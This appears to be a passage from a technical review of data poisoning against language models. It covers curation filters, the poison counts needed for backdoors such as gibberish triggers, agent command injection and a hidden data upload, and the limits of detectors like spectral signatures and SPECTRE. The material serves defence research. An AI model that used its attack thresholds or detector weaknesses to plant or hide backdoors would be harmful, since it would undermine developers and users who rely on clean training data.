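Curation removes a great deal. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, in which deleting exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed another 5.5%. Deduplication also removes repeated copies of poison. One site that Zhang and colleagues studied reused a small stock of nonsense pages, so its 179 saved pages included only 55 distinct ones. But Poison Fountain generates new text for every visit, and all 14 of its saved pages were different.

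To see what other filters catch, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public curation pipelines and ran several kinds of material through them. These are the shares that survived the three pipelines for text:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text, modelled on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
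| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM removed nearly everything, including 98.8% of pages that had already passed FineWeb's filters, so its removal of Poison Fountain text doesn't show that it can detect poison. Under the other two pipelines, Poison Fountain text survived more often than ordinary crawled pages, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a rule that most words must contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation, which also has many numbers and symbols, broke the same rule even more often.

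The fourth pipeline, StarCoder2, takes computer code from public repositories rather than web pages, so this test assumes that someone has put Poison Fountain's code in a public repository. The pipeline let through 93.6% of that code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code and in 65.2% of the sampled files that passed the filters, so the filters had removed almost none of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published poisoning attacks, and for each, the poisoned documents survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals.

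Most Poison Fountain documents contain mistakes that a careful reader could find. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts and testing code. These checks should catch many of the mistakes, but clean-label poison would pass them.

### Blocking whole sources

Developers can also judge a document by its source. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a model covering 34 European languages, using lists of websites banned in the EU for spreading propaganda. They still found similar material in the remaining Russian pages, so they sorted those pages into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including accurate history and honest war reporting.

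Removing sources can also skew a corpus. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked at pages from state-owned and state-funded media that had passed FineWeb's filters. Among the English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (An older classification of the outlets gives a rise from 33% to 82%.) The rise from about 60% in 2024 came mostly from independent outlets telling crawlers to stay away.

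State media consistently made up well under 1% of English pages, but it can still affect a model. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in training corpora. They also found that further pretraining on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

### Rewriting and training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how often planted text survives this rewriting, using 257 to 310 documents for each kind of text. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a nonsense word serving as a trigger survived in 6.7%. A plain claim that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, which is unsurprising, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting could therefore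 stop many backdoors, but it is much less effective against belief manipulation.

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would change a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of new sentences, identical except that the rivals' names were swapped, and recorded which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour the promoted name 50% of the time, and the unpoisoned models did so 52–55% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on clean examples of conversations and safe answers, and tested again. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added at two of the three poison rates they tried, measured as shares of tokens.

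| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Poisoning clearly changed the pretrained models, but fine-tuning undid most of the change, especially in the larger models. At the higher poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. The remaining shift in the largest model is too small to mean much, given only 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of rivals. The poisoned passages were laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the passages looked more like ordinary comments, the largest model ended up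 0.3 points below the unpoisoned one.

Even the lower rate would be hard to reach. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, so 0.001% of it is 59 million tokens, or more than a million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try nearly 900 million pages to place that many comments.

That calculation assumes that the poison rate determines the effect, and the table gives some reason to doubt it. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the effect on the pretrained models grew from 3.0 points to 11.2 as the models got larger. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same rate meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Because model size and the amount of poison grew together, this experiment can't separate their effects. If the amount matters more than the rate,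 an attacker might need far fewer than 900 million pages.

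## How much poison is enough, and why does it vanish in a large corpus?

Early work on pretraining measured poison as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training data and tested four attacks on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt or comply with a harmful request. The fourth manipulated the model's beliefs, for example by making it prefer one brand of printer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations to make them helpful and safe. Every attack except the one for harmful requests still had a measurable effect afterwards, and the gibberish attack did so even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

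If an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, a larger corpus is harder to poison. 0.1% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix is nearly 6 billion tokens, far more text than most attackers could plant. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison changed only when the rate did. Their experiment couldn't show which of the two made the attacks work.

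### A count that hardly grows with the corpus

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models with each number.

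Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. To test a model, the researchers measured the perplexity of its output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked almost equally well on the largest model, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

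The 2024 results fit this pattern better when expressed as token counts instead of percentages. A rate of 0.001% in 100 billion tokens is 1 million tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues measured, placing 420,000 tokens in planted comments would take attempts on about 6 million pages, down from the earlier estimate of 900 million.

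Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the rate. The timing of the poison also made no difference, whether it came a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway or at the end. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

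Adding clean text probably does little to weaken the link between a trigger and a behaviour, because training changes that link mostly through examples that contain the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters at the same poison rates, and the larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend.

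This reasoning only partly applies to belief manipulation. Honest pages about a printer brand counteract planted ones, so the number of planted pages needed should grow with the number of honest pages on the subject, though not with the rest of the corpus.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, partly explain this mathematically with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels. If the model can only weigh fixed features, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2), so reducing π a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a feature that responds to the trigger, α grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger about three times as strong. A small poisoned fraction therefore hinders the attacker less than older theory predicted.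 But this doesn't fully explain why a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough, because the trigger has to get stronger as π falls, while Souly and colleagues used the same poison at every size.

### Where 250 is not enough

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, limits the figure of 250 to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to learn and easy to measure in a model that can't yet hold a conversation.

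Further training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text only, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also report that, in smaller models, their pretraining attacks didn't survive fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did survive fine-tuning, so the evidence is mixed.

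The main challenge from 2026 concerns a more complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor had to survive the clean training and make the agent run a command the attacker chose. The researchers used two triggers: a rare string of characters, and ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts.

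| Parameters | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 | 50,000 | About 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 0 | not tested | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | not tested | 1.4 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 0 | 0 | not tested | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 0 | 0 | not tested | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 0 | not tested | not tested | 92.7 |

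The last column is 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, averaged over three runs. The other columns come from single runs, with smaller corpora for the smaller models. Single runs are very noisy here. The model with 1.7 billion parameters did worse with 500,000 poisoned documents than with 50,000, and at the highest dose the three runs of the largest model with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The table shows that 250 documents fall far short, but it can't show whether the count or the rate matters for this attack.

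The documents also differed in length, averaging about 200 tokens in Hu and colleagues' study and about 1,680 in Souly and colleagues'. The column for 2,500 short documents is therefore the fairer comparison with 250 long ones, and the attack almost always failed there too.

Other behaviours have their own thresholds. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that making a model accept a false fact typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more if the fact is implausible. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make a hidden, unauthorized upload once the date reached a certain year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is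 a weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, where it varied a hundredfold.

Clean data had one clear effect in those 161 runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most successful backdoors also activated without the trigger, which makes them easy to notice. For the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

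There is no universal number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack. For simple backdoors, though, there is good evidence that the number needed stays nearly constant across pretraining corpora that differ in size by a factor of more than 40. Defenders have to plan for a constant number, because poison then makes up a smaller share of the data as the corpus grows, which undermines most ways of finding it.

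### A good detector with almost nothing to find

A detector might flag 95% of poisoned examples and 0.1% of clean ones. In a set of 50,000 examples with 500 poisoned, it would flag 475 poisoned examples and about 50 clean ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned, it would flag about 238 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only 0.02% of its flags would be correct.

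The general formula for the share of correct flags is

et / (et + (1 − e)f),

where e is the poison rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. When e is much smaller than f, the share is roughly et/f, so it falls in step with the poison rate. For half the flags to be correct in the large corpus, the detector could flag no more than one clean document in about 4.2 million.

Reviewing a million flagged documents at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and reading them wouldn't reveal clean-label poison.

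A developer could, however, delete all the flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, too few for the gibberish attack to work. False alarms are therefore a much bigger problem for someone who wants to prove an attack or trace its source than for someone who only wants a safe model.

Mass deletion has two weaknesses. An attacker who expects to lose 95% of the poison can plant 5,000 documents instead of 250, and the corpus would still be only 0.0005% poisoned. The false alarms would also probably concentrate in unusual material, such as rare languages or technical text, where losing documents does more harm.

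### Why the average doesn't move

A defender could give up on finding individual documents and ask only whether the corpus as a whole has changed. Suppose a detector gives each document a suspicion score, and clean scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Poisoned scores are higher by d on average. If k of the n documents are poisoned, the average score of the corpus rises by kd/n. The average of n independent scores also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Dividing the rise by this chance variation gives

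z = (kd/n) / (1/√n) = kd/√n.

A z of 3 or more would be strong evidence of a change, because chance alone produces it about once in 740 tries. If d = 3, meaning poisoned documents look quite unusual, 500 poisoned examples in 50,000 give a z of 6.7. With the same d, 250 in a billion give a z of 0.02, which is too small for the average to reveal the poisoning.

The next table shows why the difference between a count and a percentage matters for detection. The share of correct flags is based on the same detector as before, and z is calculated with d = 3.

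| Documents | Correct flags, 250 poisoned | z, 250 poisoned | Correct flags, 1% poisoned | z, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 83% | 3.4 | 91% | 6.7 |
| 1 million | 19% | 0.75 | 91% | 30 |
| 1 billion | 0.02% | 0.02 | 91% | 950 |

At a fixed poison rate, z equals ed√n, so the attack becomes easier to detect as the corpus grows, but if the number of poisoned documents is fixed, it becomes harder. In a corpus of a billion documents, z would reach 3 only if the attacker planted about 32,000 documents with d = 3, or 250 documents that each lay about 380 standard deviations from the clean average. If a complex behaviour needs 50,000 documents with d = 3, z reaches 4.7, so an attack like the one on agents might be easier to detect this way.

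That last figure depends on knowing the clean average to within about 0.00003 standard deviations. Any ordinary change in the web that shifts the average by more than that would look like poison. A defender can recover some detection power by splitting the corpus into parts, if the poison is concentrated in a few of them.

### Looking at the extremes

Averaging wastes information because nearly all of the billion scores come from clean documents. Looking at the highest scores makes more sense, but a large corpus also contains many clean documents with high scores. The largest of n scores drawn from a normal distribution is near √(2 ln n), which is about 4.7 for 50,000 documents and 6.4 for a billion, though the formula runs a little high at these sizes and 6.0 is closer for a billion. A typical poisoned document with a score of 3 is therefore far below the highest clean scores.

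The expected numbers of documents above three cut-offs, for a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, are as follows.

| Cut-off | Clean documents above it | Poisoned documents above it, d = 3 | Poisoned documents above it, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350,000 | 125 | 210 |
| 5 | 287 | 6 | 40 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 6 |

With d = 3, no cut-off helps. At a cut-off of 3, the 125 poisoned documents are too few to notice, because the clean count varies by more than 1,100 by chance. At a cut-off of 6, probably no poisoned document scores high enough to be counted. With d = 4, the defender would expect one score above 6 in a clean corpus and about seven in the poisoned one. Fewer than one in 10,000 clean corpora would have seven or more such scores. The average score would still not reveal the poisoning, with a z of 0.03.

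The best cut-off depends on how rare and how unusual the poison is, which the defender doesn't know. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, analysed a way to try all cut-offs at once. They trace the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students, in which a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

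Higher criticism makes that comparison at every level of significance. Each document gets a p-value, which is the probability that a clean document would score at least as high. Let F(a) be the share of documents with a p-value of a or less. In a clean corpus, F(a) should be close to a. The statistic is the largest standardized excess over a range of small values of a:

HC = max √n (F(a) − a) / √(a(1 − a)).

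This measures whether there are too many high scores, and it doesn't require any one score to be extreme.

Ingster, another statistician, had already worked out the limit of what any such test can do. In Donoho and Jin's notation, the poison rate is n^(−β) and the displacement d is √(2r ln n). When β is between ½ and ¾, detection becomes reliable in very large samples if r is greater than β − ½. Below that boundary every method fails, even one designed with knowledge of the poison rate and d. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without that knowledge. For 250 documents in a billion, β is about 0.73, so r must exceed 0.23, which means d must exceed about 3.1. With poison this rare, checking only the highest score has almost the same boundary. Higher criticism has a larger advantage when poison is more common and each poisoned document stands out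 less.

The requirement of 3.1 standard deviations assumes that the defender knows the clean distribution exactly, far out into its tail, and nothing guarantees this for web text. Suppose clean scores had the same standard deviation but fell off exponentially on both sides, more slowly than the normal curve. The highest of a billion clean scores would then be about 14, and about 100,000 clean documents would score above 6, where the normal curve predicts one. A defender who relied on the normal curve would conclude that a clean corpus was under attack.

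### The same limit in benchmark testing

People who test language models have a closely related problem. If some questions from a benchmark were in the training data, the model's score may be too high. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat the model's answers as a mixture of the kind introduced for poison, with a share α of m questions that the model has seen. They prove that detection depends on

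αρ√m = kρ/√m,

where k is the number of seen questions and ρ measures how differently the model behaves on them. For a test that averages a score, d takes the place of ρ, and the formula becomes the one for z. No test can do better than ρ allows.

Their theorem also gives a limit for finite samples, which applies to poison because the mathematics is the same. If both distributions are normal and d = 3, ρ is about 90. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, any test that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean corpora can then detect the attack at most 46% of the time. If d = 2, the limit is 8%.

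Shihab and colleagues then checked how well the theory works for planning tests. Measurements on questions known to be seen or unseen predicted the power of later tests fairly well. But when they used the simple formula to calculate how many questions a test would need, the results missed the target in all nine valid cases. Simulating the actual test in advance worked better. They conclude that a finding of "no evidence" means little unless the tester also reports how much contamination the test could have detected. The same is true of a corpus scan that finds no poison.

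### Why the validation loss stays normal

Developers routinely measure a model's loss on validation data, which is clean text kept out of training. Poison that makes the model worse at ordinary text should raise this loss, but a small amount barely raises it.

To see why, take a model with one parameter, θ, and let the loss on clean text be ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0. The poisoned text has a loss with slope g at that point. Training on a mixture with poison rate e then minimizes approximately ½hθ² + egθ, so the parameter settles at θ = −eg/h. The loss on clean text rises by

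½hθ² = e²g²/(2h).

The parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss rises only with the square of that rate, because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* for models with any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

If poisoning 1% of the data raised the clean loss by 1%, and the rise grew with the square of the poison rate, a rate of 0.00016% would raise the loss by about 3 parts in 10 billion. When Halder and colleagues pretrained language models on corrupted text, perplexity on clean text instead rose as a non-integer power of the poison rate, and that power changed with model size and training time. Even if the rise were proportional to the poison rate, it would be less than 2 parts in a million in this example.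 This is an extrapolation, because Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. They also compared each poisoned model with a matching clean one, which a developer who trains only one model doesn't have.

Backdoor experiments have also found that poisoning barely changes benchmark accuracy. When Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned model with the original on standard benchmarks, no accuracy score changed by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without, even at a poison rate of 0.1%. Validation text doesn't contain the trigger, so it can't set off the behaviour the attacker planted.

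Training loss is no better as a warning. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' set-ups, four runs that differed only in random seed finished with losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

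## How do the standard detectors work, and which of their assumptions break?

The best-known detectors use a neural network, usually one trained on the suspect data, to score how suspicious examples are. A network that has learned a backdoor must respond internally to the trigger, so its representations or losses may separate poisoned examples from clean ones even when the poisoned examples look normal to a person. These detectors often work very well on the small labelled datasets they were designed for.

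### Finding two groups in one class

In the stop-sign attack, the poisoned network classifies both stop signs with stickers and real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but it classifies the stop signs that way because of the sticker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this difference in the network's last hidden layer. They train the network on the suspect data, collect the representations of all examples with the same label, and compress each representation to ten numbers. They then split the class in two with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.

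K-means produces two groups whether or not any examples are poisoned, so the defender needs a second check. The most reliable one in these tests was to train a new model without one of the groups and have it classify the examples left out. The model mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, and mostly gives poisoned ones the label of the class they came from, such as "stop sign". This check depends on the poisoned labels being wrong, so it would probably miss clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

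With 10% of each class poisoned in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples into poisoned and clean. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. Activation clustering also perfectly separated the poisoned examples in a set of film reviews, where the attacker had added an odd signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

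Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare examples within a class, but they score each one separately. Write r_i for the representation of example i and r̄ for the average over its class. The method first centres the representations by computing r_i − r̄. It then stacks the results as the rows of a matrix and finds the top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The suspicion score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

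s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrains the network.

Poison can attract v because it adds variance. If a share e of the class is poisoned, and the poison's average representation lies at a distance D from the clean average, the poison adds e(1 − e)D² to the variance along the line between the two. Tran and colleagues prove that v separates the groups reliably whenever

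D² ≥ 6σ²/e,

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At a poison rate of 5%, the poison must lie about 11σ from the clean average. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it must lie about 4,900σ away. The condition guarantees success but isn't strictly necessary, so the method can also work at shorter distances.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In their main results, the filter missed no poisoned images in nine of the 16 runs and at most 57 in each of the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

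Correctly labelled poison was much harder to find. In one test from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of the 800 images in the target class were clean-label poison. The detector was given the target class and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poison, and in the best case it found almost half.

### Correcting for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures fail when clean examples vary more in some other direction than they do in the direction of the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this is common even on CIFAR-10. Their detector first keeps only the k leading directions of the representations. It then estimates the average μ and the covariance Σ of the clean examples. (The covariance records how much the representations vary in every direction.) Finally, it rescales each representation:

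w_i = Σ^(−1/2)(r_i − μ).

This step, called whitening, makes clean examples vary equally in all directions, so the poison should stand out whichever direction it lies in.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so an ordinary covariance estimate would include the poisoned ones. Whitening would then shrink the data along the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which limits how far a minority of unusual examples can pull the result. In one test with 125 poisoned images, each with a single altered pixel, the detector found none without whitening, 51 with an ordinary covariance estimate and 124 with the robust one.

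The final score is

s_i = w_iᵀQw_i / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)),

where S is the covariance of all the whitened examples, including the poison, ‖S‖ is its largest variance in any direction and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0, the score depends only on how far an example lies from the centre. As α grows, the leading direction counts for more, and in the limit only that direction counts, as with spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, because either extreme fails on some attacks.

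They also tested SPECTRE on the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues. The target class had 5,000 clean images of deer. The table shows how many poisoned images each method found in one version of the attack.

| Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |

A clean-label attack doesn't always defeat a detector, even when it poisons only 62 images, about 0.1% of CIFAR-10. But the researchers gave every method the number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

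Later results for SPECTRE were less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic datasets condensed from larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison well in some cases based on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset.

### Comparing an example with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* was designed for feature collision, in which a poisoned image of a frog has nearly the same representation as an image of an airplane. For each training example, the defender finds the k examples with the nearest representations and discards the example if its label isn't the most common one among them. The poisoned frog's nearest neighbors are mostly airplanes, so the defender discards it even though its label, "frog", is correct.

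The CIFAR-10 test used 16 sets of 50 poisoned images, each set making up 0.1% of the training data. With k = 5,000, the method removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. It removed about 300 clean images for every 50 poisoned ones, so about one in seven of the removed images was poisoned. Losing those clean images hardly mattered on such a small dataset.

The network that computed the representations had trained only on clean data. The number of neighbours also has to be more than about twice the number of poisoned examples, or the poison can outvote the clean examples around it. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), an attack paper, reports that the poison usually went undetected when it outnumbered the examples in the target's true class. The defence was also weaker when the target belonged to none of the classes in the training set. A similar problem could arise on the web,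 where an obscure subject may have fewer clean pages than the 250 documents that a simple backdoor needs.

### Catching what the network learns too fast

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, treat the low training loss that Turner and colleagues saw on poisoned images as a warning sign. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. Each time, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

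The difference soon disappears, because the network also learns the clean images. Li and colleagues preserve it with a modified loss,

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and γ is 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it up again. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones still fall below it because the trigger makes them so easy to learn. After 20 passes, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. The rest of training raises the loss on those images and lowers it on the others, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

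Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The success rates of both clean-label backdoors fell below 0.1%. In Li and colleagues' comparison on six attacks, activation clustering and spectral signatures did poorly on four, including both clean-label backdoors. These two detectors worked well on small, fixed triggers but poorly on triggers spread across the whole image.

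The defender needs to isolate only a small part of the poison, but the isolated set has to be fairly pure. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the poison rate is much higher than the 1% of the data they set aside. They acknowledge that some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, which is 0.1–0.2% of CIFAR-10.

The table summarizes what each detector needs.

| Detector | Class labels | Network it uses | What the defender must know or assume about the poison |
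|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | Trained on the suspect data | It forms its own group |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Trained on the suspect data | An upper limit on its amount |
| SPECTRE | Yes | Trained on the suspect data | Its share of the class |
| Deep k-NN | Yes | Trained on clean data | It is less than half of k |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Yes, as published | Trained on the suspect data | The network learns it quickly, and it is well above 1% of the data |

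### No class labels

Web text has no class labels, so detectors can't compare documents within a class or check a document's label against those of its neighbours. Image models can also learn without labels. The closest image equivalent of language-model pretraining is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to give two crops of one picture similar representations or to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

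*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared seven existing detectors, including four of those above, across 56 combinations of attack and training method. In self-supervised learning, the detectors that could be adapted to work without labels each found less than 26% of the poison on average. Detectors based on representations also lost much of their accuracy in transfer learning, where a developer fine-tunes an existing network. Fine-tuned networks represented poisoned and clean examples more similarly than networks trained from scratch did. Developers who fine-tune a language model also start from an existing network.

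Even with labels and training from scratch, the results depended heavily on the attack and the poison rate. The older detectors did worse when the rate was very low (0.05%) or very high (20%), and all of them failed on the most advanced clean-label backdoor in the study.

Pan and colleagues' detector, ASSET, trains the network to respond differently to clean and poisoned data. The defender starts with 1,000 clean images, which need no labels. One training step makes the network's class scores more equal on those images, and the next makes them less equal on the suspect data. For clean images in the suspect data, the two steps roughly cancel, because similar images went through the first step. Poisoned images go through only the second step, so their scores end up far apart, which lets the defender identify them.

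This basic version fails when poison is rare, because most batches of suspect data then contain little or none. ASSET therefore uses another, smaller network to pick out the most suspicious examples in each batch, and applies the second step only to those. With this addition, it was the only method to detect the advanced clean-label attack. Its average detection rate also beat that of the best older methods by 69.3% in self-supervised learning and 33.2% in transfer learning.

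ASSET removes the need for labels, but it would have trouble with a language-model corpus. If a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, arrived in batches of 1,000, at most 250 of the million batches would contain a poisoned document. In all the others, the most suspicious documents would be clean, and training would push those away from the rest.

Researchers have also adapted the older detectors to models that process code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a version of activation clustering that uses the last hidden layer's output for every example in the dataset. The version of spectral signatures in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still computes a separate average for each label, so it can't be applied directly to unlabelled code. The attacks in that study succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned, though that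 is a high rate for pretraining.

### A class with thousands of topics

A defender without labels could treat the whole corpus as one class. Some early results suggest that a mixed class isn't a problem. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, and activation clustering still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and spectral signatures removed every poisoned car image from the class.

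Chen and colleagues suggest that the representations of the three digits stayed close together because the network had one label for all of them, so training never required it to tell them apart. That explanation wouldn't apply to text, where the next word depends heavily on whether a page is about cricket or cooking. Training a language model therefore pushes the representations of different topics apart.

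For example, a collection might have equal numbers of cooking and cricket pages, with each page described by two numbers. The first is around −10 for cooking and +10 for cricket. The second is around 0 for clean pages and 10 for poisoned ones. Both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker poisons the two topics equally. The variance of the first number is 10² + 1 = 101. If e is the poison rate, the variance of the second is 1 + e(1 − e) × 10², or 5.75 at a rate of 5%. The table compares this collection with one that has a single topic, where the first number is around 0 for every page.

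| Collection | Poison rate | Variance of topic number | Variance of poison number | Average score, clean pages | Average score, poisoned pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 5% | 1 | 5.75 | 1.25 | 91 |
| Two topics | 5% | 101 | 5.75 | 101 | 101 |
| Two topics | 50% | 101 | 26 | 101 | 101 |

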